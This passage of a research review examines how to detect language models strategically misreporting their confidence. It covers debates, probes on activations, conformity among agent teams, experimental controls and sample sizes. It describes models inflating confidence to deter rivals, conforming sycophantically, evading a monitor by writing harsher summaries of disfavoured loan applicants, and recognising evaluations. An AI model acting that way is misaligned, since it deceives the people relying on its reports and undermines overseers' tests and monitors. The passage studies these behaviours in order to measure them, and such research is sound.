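| Model | Captures | Royal piece found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, higher output limit | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Flash-Lite was strikingly miscalibrated, and the result held up in a second batch of games (0 of 22 captures in the first, 1 of 40 in the second). The other samples are too small to rank the models reliably. The task was very hard, and no method that Joshi tried, including a program with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat giving every piece an equal chance. A well-calibrated player would therefore have stated low probabilities and avoided confident wrong guesses.

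General overconfidence is a plausible cause of Flash-Lite's result, since the model was also one of the worst-calibrated on the multiple-choice questions described earlier. Joshi argues that it can't explain the result, because about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score came from these confident captures. But the Brier score would produce such a concentration for almost any overconfident player, because a wrong guess at 70% scores 0.49, while a wrong guess at 10% scores 0.01.

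Flash-Lite's captures were a poor guide to its stated beliefs, since chess players capture pieces for many reasons. In 91 captures where it had named at least two possible squares for the royal piece, it took a piece on a named square only 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In one game, it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the royal one. Inferring its belief from the winning move would wrongly suggest that it knew where the royal piece was.

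### Reading beliefs from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal activations. To build one, a researcher records the activations in many situations where the fact is known, fits the classifier to some of these cases, and tests it on the rest. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, in three kinds of game. They used activations from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, recorded as the models were about to choose an action. They also asked the models about the same facts.

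The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts, which suggests that the models had information they didn't report. But nobody was in a position to be misled by the answers, so a more accurate internal signal doesn't by itself mean that a model is hiding what it knows.

The comparison favours the probes, however, because they learned from the correct answers to hundreds or thousands of games, while the models had to answer without any training on the task. The models' stated answers were more accurate in only one game, which involved a secret word. Sobotka and colleagues could not use an ordinary trained probe for that game, so they compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words. They attribute the result to this cruder method, but it is also consistent with the other probes gaining part of their advantage from training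 on correct answers.

A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's direction for a different belief, then checked whether the model's choices moved toward those it would make if that belief were true. In games where two players repeatedly choose between two actions, the choices moved that way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the rate was close to 50%. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices more than shifting the activations did, but neither method consistently improved their payoffs. The activations therefore contain some of what drives a model's choices, but a probe's output can't simply replace q.

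### Token probabilities in a debate

Token probabilities are easier to obtain when the service provides them. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, recorded them while two copies of GPT-4o mini debated how to grade student essays, one arguing for a score range and the other criticising its reasoning. The researchers averaged the tokens' log probabilities over different parts of each response and measured how much these values varied. GPT-5 mini then rated the quality of the reasoning and flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence.

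| | Supporting debater | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between confidence and rated quality | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| Detection of severe failures (AUROC) | 0.804 | 0.634 |

AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen flawed response as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The signal was useful for the supporting debater and much weaker for the critic. The correlations for both are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the token probabilities and reported the strongest results. They also used only one debating model and one judge.

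A token's probability reflects how predictable the next word is, not how likely the argument is to be right or to win. A critic can choose among many objections, so each word may be less predictable even if the critic is sure that the essay is weak. Throughout the middle of the responses, the critic's average token probability was about 0.05 lower than the supporter's. Both debaters ran on the same model, so the role alone can change this measure. A researcher who treated token probability as a measure of belief might conclude that a critic who said 80% was exaggerating more than a supporter who said the same.

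### When a gap would be evidence of strategy

A gap between a model's stated confidence and another measure of its belief may come from a poor probe, caution about losses, a confusing bet, or a failure to use available information. To attribute part of the gap to strategy, researchers would have to take both measurements in a frozen-belief experiment, with and without a reward for sounding confident. The table gives an invented example that uses a probe.

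| Situation | Stated confidence | Probe estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Reward for a high number, probe unchanged | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Reward for a high number, probe also rises | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The original 15 points are not evidence of strategy, because they appear without a reward. If the stated number rises by 10 points while the probe's estimate does not change, those 10 points are good evidence of strategic misreporting. Reversing the reward, as described earlier, would strengthen that evidence. If the probe's estimate rises as much as the stated number, the belief itself may have changed, as it seems to have done in the human debaters. But words about competition in the prompt could also change the activations that the probe reads, so researchers would have to check that the probe is equally accurate under both prompts.

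A bet could replace the probe if the model expected nobody else to see it and its payoff stayed the same in both conditions. Otherwise the bet is a second public report, and the model may have the same reason to inflate it. None of these studies of bets, moves and internal signals varied the reward for the stated number in this way, so their results can't show how much of the gaps they found came from strategy and how much from error.

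## How numbers shift when the other side is a partner

A model's stated confidence can also change when it works with a partner that has no reason to mislead it. In cooperative debate, several models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The system then takes a vote or picks one of the answers. In some versions, each model also gives a confidence number that the others can see. A model should gain nothing by bluffing, because all of them are trying to get the right answer.

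The numbers may still move, for at least three reasons. The first is anchoring, a pull toward whatever number one has just seen, even an arbitrary one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that models resist anchoring when they are confident and yield to it when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. The second is conformity, which is going along with the group without being persuaded. The third is sincere updating, since a partner's confidence is evidence.

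### What an honest update looks like

Suppose two agents choose the same answer to a yes-or-no question, one with confidence c₁ and the other with c₂. If both answers were equally likely at the start and the agents' evidence is independent, the chance that they are right is

c₁c₂ / [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

Two agents that are each 70% sure of the same answer should therefore both move to about 84%. If an agent is 80% sure and its partner is 60% sure of the opposite answer, the agent should drop to about 73%.

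Models usually share training data and read each other's arguments, so their evidence overlaps. To allow for this, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, fitted a factor that shrinks the combined evidence, measured in log-odds. The best factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, two agents that are each 70% confident in an answer should move to only 75%.

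Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models actually update. Each model started from a given probability for a claim and then saw a peer's number. The weight it gave the peer was

λ = (new number − old number) / (peer's number − old number)

A model that moves from 60% to 65% after seeing a peer's 80% has a weight of 0.25. Averaging always gives a weight between 0 and 1, but some of the models' updates fell outside that range, including some that moved away from the peer's number. Dhayalkar treats this as a breakdown of the classical theory of consensus, which assumes averaging. But such updates can be rational. By the formula above, an agent at 80% that hears an independent 60% for the same claim should rise to 86%, which is a weight of about −0.3.

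The upward drift in confidence is harder to defend. In simulations based on the measured updates, small increases accumulated over many exchanges until, for four of the eight models, the simulated populations were confident in false claims.

A number that stays put can also be misleading. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each update as two pulls, one toward the peers and one toward a private prior that the agent never states. For a single probability and a single peer,

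new = old + α(peer − old) + β(prior − old)

Suppose an agent is at 70% confidence, its peer is at 90%, and its private prior is 60%, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4. The peer pulls the agent up by 4 points (0.2 × 20) and the prior pulls it down by 4 (0.4 × 10), so its stated confidence stays at 70% even though the peer influenced it.

### Showing and hiding the numbers

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, ran debates with and without visible confidence. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 for two rounds after each model had first answered independently. The confidence came either from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or from a number the model stated. In the main versions, the researchers used questions with known answers to rescale the confidence before showing it. The table gives accuracy for the Llama pairing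 on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| | No confidence shown | Token-based confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.8% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.7% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Pair's final answer | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The last row slightly overstates the benefit of seeing the numbers, because the system also used them to settle disagreements, taking the more confident model's answer instead of choosing at random. But the two models' own accuracy rose by about 4 points on average, so most of the 5-point gain came from better individual answers. Strategic reporting is an unlikely cause, particularly with the token-based numbers, which the researchers calculated and the models never stated.

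When Lin and Hooi showed the models the scores, they also told them to pay special attention to the scores and to look harder at answers with low ones. The gain therefore combines the effect of seeing the scores with the effect of being told to use them.

Whether sharing confidence helped also depended on how well the numbers tracked correctness. When GPT-4o mini debated Phi-4 on MMLU, rescaled token-based confidence raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy with the raw version was 80.1%. After the first round, there were 99 cases in which one model was right, the other was wrong and their raw token-based scores differed, and the correct model had the higher score in only 27 of them. Accuracy reached 82.9% with raw stated confidence, so rescaling isn't always necessary.

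The benefit was smaller in other tests. Elahi and colleagues ran their own version of Lin and Hooi's method with smaller models on five benchmarks, and on each one its average score was within one point of plain debate's.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) has the cleanest test of what happens when models can see each other's confidence scores. Three different models worked together on logic puzzles in which they had to identify who was lying. The models always gave confidence scores, hidden from the others by default, and one experiment made the scores visible while keeping everything else the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that visibility offered limited gains, but with 100 puzzles per configuration, they could easily have missed a modest effect. If the models solved about half the puzzles, the standard error of a difference between two independent sets of 100 would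 be 7 percentage points.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to use confidence numbers. They start from a simple theory in which an agent adds one count for each answer it sees, and its expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Weighting the counts by confidence should raise that expected belief if confident answers are right more often. For example, if three agents give a wrong answer with confidence 4 out of 10 and two give the right one with confidence 9, the wrong answer leads 3 to 2 on a plain count but trails 12 to 18 on a weighted one.

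Their training rewarded right answers and scored the stated confidence with the logarithmic rule described earlier. They compared these models with ones trained only to pick the best answer from the group. With varied starting answers in both cases, the models trained on confidence did better in 11 of 12 comparisons (two models on six benchmarks), by 1.4 points on average. This is modest evidence that calibrated numbers help a group, but the two versions were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing a partner's number.

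### How far a partner moves the stated number

Those results all concern accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) also reports the models' stated confidence. The experiment used teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In one condition, each agent saw the answers, confidence and reasoning of its nine peers. In the two control conditions, each agent either reviewed only its own previous answer or saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives average stated confidence in the last round.

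| Model and questions | Peers visible | Own answer only | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 97.9 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 89.3 | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 95.1 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 84.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 |

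Seeing peers changed average confidence by less than 2 points in every row. In five of the six rows, unrelated reasoning produced a higher average than the peers did, so even these small shifts may have little to do with what the peers wrote.

The agents' answers changed more than their confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents gave the majority's previous answer 85.5% of the time, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call sycophancy. However, identical models often agree without any exchange. On average, 81.7% of a team's agents gave the same answer without seeing each other's work, compared with 90.1% after debate. The 8-point difference is a better estimate of how much debate increased agreement.

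*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) draws the same distinction for individual agents. It counts a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when asked to reflect alone and then adopted its peers' answer after seeing their position without their reasons. Of 5,200 cases, 960 met that test, while 1,923 counted as reconsideration. Without the reflection step, a researcher could have mistaken many changes that agents make on their own for conformity.

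Some agents that conform don't seem to be persuaded. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents answered questions that depended on an intermediate fact, such as which country the Sagrada Família is in, and then met peers who all gave a different answer. In three of four models, the internal activations of agents that gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer. This was true of all four models when the earlier answer was hidden or removed from the prompt, so the activations did not just reflect text the agent could still read. Finding that an agent represents a fact is weaker evidence than finding that it believes the fact, but the result suggests that a report can move away from q even when nothing rewards the change.

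Hiding the earlier answer also raised how often one model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in, from 8% to 89%. An experiment that compares partners with opponents should therefore either show the model its own earlier answer in both conditions or hide it in both.

### Whether the number or the argument persuades

Models in *CRAwDAD* tended to yield to confident partners and to become more confident after switching. If they had only the numbers to go on, that rise would be a mistake. A model that is 80% sure of "yes" and meets an equally well-informed partner who is 90% sure of "no" should switch, but it should then be only 69% sure. A good argument could justify a higher number, for instance by exposing a mistake in the model's calculation.

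The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no version with the confidence removed. Its prompt also told the first speaker to be confident, which may be one reason neither model ever went below 60%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) splits each incoming message into its answer and its reasoning, and makes the agent answer right after reading, before it can write any reasoning of its own. Adding the confidence number as a third part would help separate the explanations by showing how much the number alone affects the agent's answer.

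Whether peers commit to an answer can affect how much confidence models state. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) varied the number of peers who committed, and models' stated confidence fell nearly nine times as far when none did as when six did.

### Numbers with little information and no room to rise

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's first round, before any agent had seen a peer's response, 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents gave the same score. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. After debate on the arithmetic problems, Ministral's average confidence was 98.1, but only 14.4% of its answers were right. A partner can learn almost nothing from such scores, and rescaling doesn't help much, because it turns every 100 into the same lower number.

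These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but a panel of GPT-5.5 agents in *More Debate, Same Evidence* had a similar problem. Their confidence after discussion was only weakly related to whether they were right, though discussion did make it slightly more useful. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

Scores at the maximum also make strategic inflation hard to detect, since a model already at 100 can't go higher. If 80% of a model's reports are at 100 and an incentive adds 10 points to each of the rest, the average rises by only 2 points, which a small study would probably miss. Harder questions won't necessarily bring scores below the maximum, as Ministral's arithmetic results show. But the maximum only prevents increases, so rewarding a model for looking unsure can still reveal strategic reporting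 that would be missed by rewarding it for looking sure.

A finer measure may also help, such as Dhayalkar's average of all the two-digit numbers a model might state, weighted by their probabilities. If a model is 90% likely to write 99 and 10% likely to write 50, this average is about 94, and it can rise even if the model writes 99 both before and after. The ceiling is a poor explanation for why private and public bets did not differ in the adversarial debates, because the opening bets there averaged about 64.

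### What a partner adds to an experiment with an opponent

An opponent's stated confidence can anchor a debater's own, just as a partner's can. Researchers who compare hidden and visible numbers only between opponents could mistake this anchoring for strategy. By also testing partners, they can estimate how much visibility changes the reported confidence when a debater gains nothing by misleading the other side. The figures below are invented.

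| Other side | Numbers hidden | Numbers visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 65% | 69% | +4 points |
| Opponent | 65% | 75% | +10 points |

Only the 6 points left after subtracting the 4 seen with a partner could reflect strategic misreporting. The subtraction assumes that visibility alone has the same effect in both settings. If a model gives more weight to a partner's number than to an opponent's, as it might, subtracting all 4 points would underestimate strategic misreporting.

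"Visible" can also mean either that a model sees the other side's number or that the other side sees the model's. Only seeing another number can cause anchoring, so reports given before that, such as the opening bets in the adversarial debates, can't be anchored. For those reports, the partner condition measures only the effect of having an audience. The cooperative studies above mostly changed both kinds of visibility at once, so none of them provides a figure that researchers could subtract from the results of an opponent experiment.

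A partner condition can also give models a reason to exaggerate. Lin and Hooi's system chose the most confident model's answer, which would reward exaggeration if the models knew the rule and cared whose answer was chosen. Even an agent that wants only the right answer might exaggerate if it expects its partner to give its stated confidence too little weight. The partner condition is a better baseline if the group's reward doesn't depend on whose answer is chosen and the models are told this in the prompt.

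## Measures and controls that tell the two errors apart

Each experiment described so far rules out some explanations and leaves others open. Prasad and Nguyen changed who could see a bet, but the debaters had little to gain from showing it. Arghal and colleagues told the model its true chance of success but never rewarded it for looking unsure. Zhou and colleagues kept each agent's work fixed but rewarded only high numbers. A single experiment could combine their controls.

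### One design with three factors

Suppose a model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right. Another agent then decides whether to use the answer, if it is a partner, or whether to compete on the same question, if it is a rival. The experimenter varies whether the other agent sees that probability, and whether the agent is a partner, a rival the model benefits from deterring, or a rival it benefits from luring in.

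The third factor is the model's belief, which can be supplied, frozen or unknown. The experimenter supplies it by telling the model its true chance of success, or freezes it by recording the model's answer and neutral confidence once and reusing them under every payoff. If the belief is unknown, the model solves the question again each time. Crossing the three factors gives 18 combinations.

In every combination, the model should be scored for accuracy in the same way and should write a short speech for the other agent. Because of the speech, sincere confidence could be useful even when the number is hidden, so motivated belief could appear there too. The model gives its number before it sees anyone else's. A separate version tests for anchoring by first showing the model a number that is drawn at random and described as random.

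The table gives the change each explanation predicts from a neutral re-report. One of the explanations is competitive habit, a tendency to sound sure in any contest, which could have raised the Amsterdam receivers' hidden numbers.

| Explanation | Partner | Rival to deter | Rival to lure | If the number is hidden | If the true chance is supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable miscalibration | No change | No change | No change | No change | Error disappears |
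| Strategy | No change | Up | Down | Shift disappears | Shift remains |
| Motivated belief | No change | Up | Down | Shift remains | Shift should disappear |
| Competitive habit | No change | Up | Up | Shift remains | Shift may remain |
| Anchoring | Toward displayed number | Toward displayed number | Toward displayed number | Shift remains if the model still sees the other number | Shift should shrink |
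| Noise | Same average | Same average | Same average | Same average | Less scatter |

Strategy is the only explanation in the table that predicts opposite shifts for the two rivals and no shift when the number is hidden. One contrast captures this:

strategic shift = (shown − hidden, when deterring) − (shown − hidden, when luring)

This comparison cancels out stable errors and habits. It showed a 9-point effect for the men in Amsterdam, which a test of deterrence alone would have missed.

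Real results will usually have several causes. If the model's hidden confidence numbers are also higher when it is deterring a rival than when it is luring one, either its belief has changed or the wording used to describe the two rivals has affected the numbers. Asking a neutral question after the speech helps distinguish these explanations, because a changed belief should persist for a while after the payoff is gone.

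Supplying the belief gives the most control, but the model then only has to repeat a number or misstate it. Leaving the belief unknown is closest to real use, but accuracy can change between conditions, as it did on the mathematics questions in the Confidence Game. Freezing the belief is probably the best single choice. An experimenter who can run only four combinations should freeze it and cross hidden and shown numbers with the two kinds of rival.

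### Six measures and what they miss

In the table below, r is the report under a payoff, n is the neutral re-report, q is the supplied or recorded belief, and c is a cutoff for selection.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from neutral | Average of (r − n) | Rises and falls that cancel out; bias already present in n |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average size of (r − q), ignoring the sign | Direction; how much is noise |
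| Crossing rate | Share of agents with q below c that state c or more | Size of the exaggeration; exaggeration away from the cutoff |
| Bluff rate | Share of tasks known to be hard that the model reports as easy | Deflation; whether the reports still carry information |
| Paired excess | One debater's number plus the other's, minus 100 | Which debater is too high; whether the belief or the report is wrong |
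| Confidence gap | Average r for right answers minus average r for wrong ones | Any constant added to every report |

Mean absolute deviation detects small shifts poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it was 18.5 points with nothing at stake. If that came from normally distributed noise around the belief, a payoff that raised every report by 10 points would raise the mean absolute deviation only to about 20.2, while the shift from neutral would be the full 10 points.

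The deviation also depends on where an agent's belief lies. In another test, Zhou and colleagues used an optimising program to choose every agent's report, under a payoff that combined selection with a Brier score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports moved 66.8 points on average, against about 20 for each of the two Qwen models, even though its original confidence was the most accurate. The same program chose all the reports, so the difference can't mean that DeepSeek is more inclined to bluff. Zhou and colleagues also warn against that reading, and point instead to the distance between an agent's belief and the cutoff.

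A bluff rate needs to be read alongside the error rate on easy tasks. Suppose one agent reports every task as easy, and another reports hard tasks as easy and easy tasks as hard. Both have a bluff rate of 100%. The first agent's reports are useless, but a user who knows the second agent's habit can reverse its reports and make no mistakes. Arghal and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Across their six prompts, reports carried 0.363 to 0.486 bits of information about a task's difficulty, and a trusting user's loss fell steadily as the information increased. The loss followed the amount of information more closely than it followed the rate of misreporting.

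The average paired excess is another form of the zero-sum test described earlier, so it still works when one side has an advantage. That matters because Prasad and Nguyen's AI jury gave about 70% of its verdicts to the side opposing the motion. By the end of the self-debates, both sides claimed a more than 75% chance of winning in 35.0% of the private debates and 33.3% of the public ones.

### Recoverable and lost information

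Adding 10 percentage points to every confidence report does less lasting damage than stating 95% for every answer. Suppose half the questions a model answers are easy and half are hard, and the model knows that it gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right.

| Reports (easy, hard) | Confidence gap | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80%, 40% | 16.7 points | 0.200 | 0.200 |
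| Everything 10 points higher: 90%, 50% | 16.7 points | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| Everything at 95% | 0 points | 0.363 | 0.240 |

A user with enough past results can undo the uniform inflation by learning that answers reported at 90% are right 80% of the time and those reported at 50% are right 40% of the time. When every report is 95%, the user can learn only that 60% of the answers are right. Correcting 95% to 60% removes the average exaggeration of 35 points, which accounts for 0.35² = 0.1225 of the extra Brier penalty. The remaining 0.04 is the variance of the two success rates around their average. No correction can remove it, because the reports no longer show which answers came from easy questions. A user who wants to accept only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right would have to reject them all.

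The confidence gap can shrink without any loss of information. If the model reported 98% on easy questions and 94% on hard ones, the gap would fall to 1.7 points, but the user could still convert the numbers back. Measuring how often a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one is therefore also useful, since this rate changes only if the reports change order or different reports become equal.

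Reports pooled across tasks can pass a calibration check, as the constant report of 60% did earlier. If a supervisor approved every answer stated at 60% or more, an agent that always said 60% would have its answers approved even on the harder half of the tasks. Lovén and colleagues therefore compare reports with the success rate on each task.

Arghal and colleagues' division of the user's loss follows the same distinction:

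total loss = (earnings with honest reports − earnings of an informed user) + (earnings of an informed user − earnings of a trusting user)

The first bracket measures lost information, and the second measures what a user could recover by knowing how often strategic agents bluff. The lost share rose from 59% when 10% of agents were honest to 95% when 90% were. That makes sense, because a user who deals mostly with honest agents gains little by doubting them.

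### How many reports a comparison needs

The opening bets in Prasad and Nguyen's private and public self-debates had a standard deviation of about 16 points, with 120 bets per condition. If the bets were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

16 × √(1/120 + 1/120) ≈ 2.1 points

A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power), which is 5.8 points here. A true shift of 3 points would produce a significant result only about 30% of the time.

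But the bets aren't independent. Two come from each debate and twelve from each model. When observations come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ inside each group, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the two bets in a debate correlated at 0.5, the smallest shift that the comparison could reliably detect would rise from 5.8 to 7.1 points. Grouping by model could raise it more. The published averages and standard deviations imply that about 36% of the variation in private bets lies between models, which would multiply the sampling variance by about 5. If the public debates had used ten different models, the smallest detectable shift would have been about 13 points.

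Prasad and Nguyen used the same ten models in both conditions, which removes most of this problem. Subtracting each model's private average from its public average cancels out the model's usual level of confidence. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 4.7 points and a standard error of 1.5, which gives the p-value of 0.708 that Prasad and Nguyen report. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower in public to 3 points higher. With only ten models, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points. A large average rise in public is therefore unlikely for these ten models, assuming the two prompts differed only in visibility.

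The same calculation gives no sign that some models inflated their stated confidence in public while others deflated it. Ordinary variation between bets would give the ten differences a standard deviation of about 5.0 points, slightly more than the 4.7 observed. However, a test with twelve bets per model could easily miss such a pattern.

Detecting small shifts takes far more data. The middle column below assumes 80% power and independent reports with a standard deviation of 16 points. The last column extends Lovén and colleagues' bound, given earlier, to smaller amounts of inflation.

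| Shift or inflation | Reports per condition | Answers with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40 | 600 |
| 5 points | 160 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 4,000 | 60,000 |

In both columns, halving the effect quadruples the number of samples needed. Comparing reports takes fewer samples than checking them against outcomes, because a single right or wrong answer is a very noisy measure of a probability. Checking outcomes is more efficient when a model always reports 100% confidence, because one wrong answer then shows that this is too high. If the model's true accuracy is 95%, there is a 95% chance of at least one error in 59 answers.

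Reversing the incentive also reduces the number of reports needed. With 120 independent reports in each of the four essential combinations, the contrast defined earlier has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the experiment would usually detect a contrast of 8.2 points. If the model raises its stated confidence when the incentive is to deter by as much as it lowers it when the incentive is to lure, a contrast of that size corresponds to a shift of 4.1 points in each direction.

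Freezing the belief helps for a similar reason, because each report is paired with its own neutral counterpart. Zhou and colleagues' confidence interval for the effect of selection implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a study of that size would usually detect a shift of about 4 points. They resampled whole queries to calculate the interval, because the six agents working on a query don't give independent reports. Arghal and colleagues resampled questions because many of theirs appeared more than once. Neither method shows how much the results would vary with other models, and adding more queries wouldn't show it either.

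### When a shift is deliberate

As defined earlier, a gap between the confidence a model reports and what it believes is strategic if the payoff causes it. Calling the gap deliberate also implies that the model chose the number because of what it expected the listener to do.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, separates conditioned deception, which is a learned response to a cue, from tactical deception, which depends on its expected effect on what someone believes. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly no longer believes it, habit is the more likely explanation. Tactical deception would stop when it no longer worked, as a poker player would stop bluffing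 against an opponent who never folds.

The researchers give a harder case from machine learning. Training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to write more critical summaries of the disfavoured applicants. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, and the summaries would look the same in either case.

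For confidence reports, the equivalent of the sceptical owner is a different kind of rival. The experimenter keeps the payoffs and the competitive language but tells the model either that the rival ignores the number or that it treats high numbers as bluffs and competes when it sees them. A model that has learned to sound sure around rivals would still state a high number in both cases, whereas a tactical model would return to its neutral number with the first rival and state a lower one to deter the second. This test is stricter than changing the payoff, because training could also teach a model to raise its number whenever a prompt offers a reward for being selected.

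The Confidence Game offers some evidence of this kind. Across the 100 combinations of beliefs and time weights, the model bluffed more where it rated the user as more likely to delegate after a high report (a correlation of 0.63). But it stated that likelihood in the same reply as the report, and Arghal and colleagues didn't vary it independently.

A privately stated plan strengthens the case for strategic misreporting, but, as with the debaters' notes, the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that future models may be able to deceive without writing anything down, which would make that evidence even weaker.

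A pattern should also hold when the prompt is reworded. The model in the Confidence Game bluffed often whatever the prompt, but the factors that seemed to drive its bluffing changed with the question. When Arghal and colleagues asked only for a report, bluffing rose by 10 percentage points as the present became more important and hardly changed with the user's trust in the agent's honesty. When they also asked how likely the user was to delegate, the effect of the present almost disappeared, and bluffing rose by 41 points between the lowest and highest levels of trust. It is therefore much safer to claim that this model overstates its chances than to claim anything about how it weighs its reputation.

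The wording of a prompt can also change what a model believes. In one of the DeepMind tests, Google's Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It was very hard to persuade otherwise, and the researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. By contrast, it almost always dropped the characters from the MASK benchmark when told to stop role-playing. A prompt that describes a model as a weak competitor might likewise lower its actual confidence. Follow-up questions can help, but a model that is lying may repeat the lie however the question is rephrased, so consistent answers don't prove sincerity.

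It is reasonable to call a shift deliberate if it follows the listener's expected response, the number given under a neutral prompt doesn't change, and both results hold across several wordings. A stated plan is further evidence but shouldn't be required. None of the experiments on language models described so far meets all three conditions.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it realises it is in an experiment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% to 89% across the models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and each company's newest model tested did better than its oldest.

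This measures what models can recognise when asked, not what they think about unprompted. But relying on models to mention a test would miss many cases. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though they didn't clearly act as if they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

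Games about confidence are probably easy to recognise as tests because they contain payoff formulas and invented rivals. When the DeepMind researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, it often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher. It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. The model might report honestly because it expects the researchers to check, or bluff freely because a simulated rival can't be harmed. Recognition also weakens the comparison between hidden and shown numbers, because a model that assumes researchers read its "hidden" number may adjust that number too. A strategic shift would then look like motivated belief.

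One control is to show transcripts from each combination to fresh copies of the model and ask whether the transcripts look like tests. If the deterring and luring prompts seem equally artificial, recognition of a test is less likely to explain the difference between them. The researcher should choose the questions separately for each model, because Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another. The transcripts should also come from the model under study. In ratings of real conversations, they found that which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation, and Claude's replies generally looked more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini.

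Even if every combination looks equally artificial, the size of the shift may differ in real use. A company that already assigns jobs to agents based on their stated confidence could test this by changing the selection rule for a random half of its jobs and telling the agents which rule applies.

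## Payment schemes and channels that keep reports honest

When a coordinator uses reported confidence to select an agent, a proper scoring rule fails to keep reports honest near the cutoff, because a small exaggeration barely lowers an agent's expected score but gains it the full benefit of being selected. The most direct remedy is to take back that benefit.

### Cancelling the gain

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall, so a payment for accuracy alone leaves a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier changes the payment to

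payment = proper score − the forecaster's gain from the decision

The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster receives only the proper score and does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

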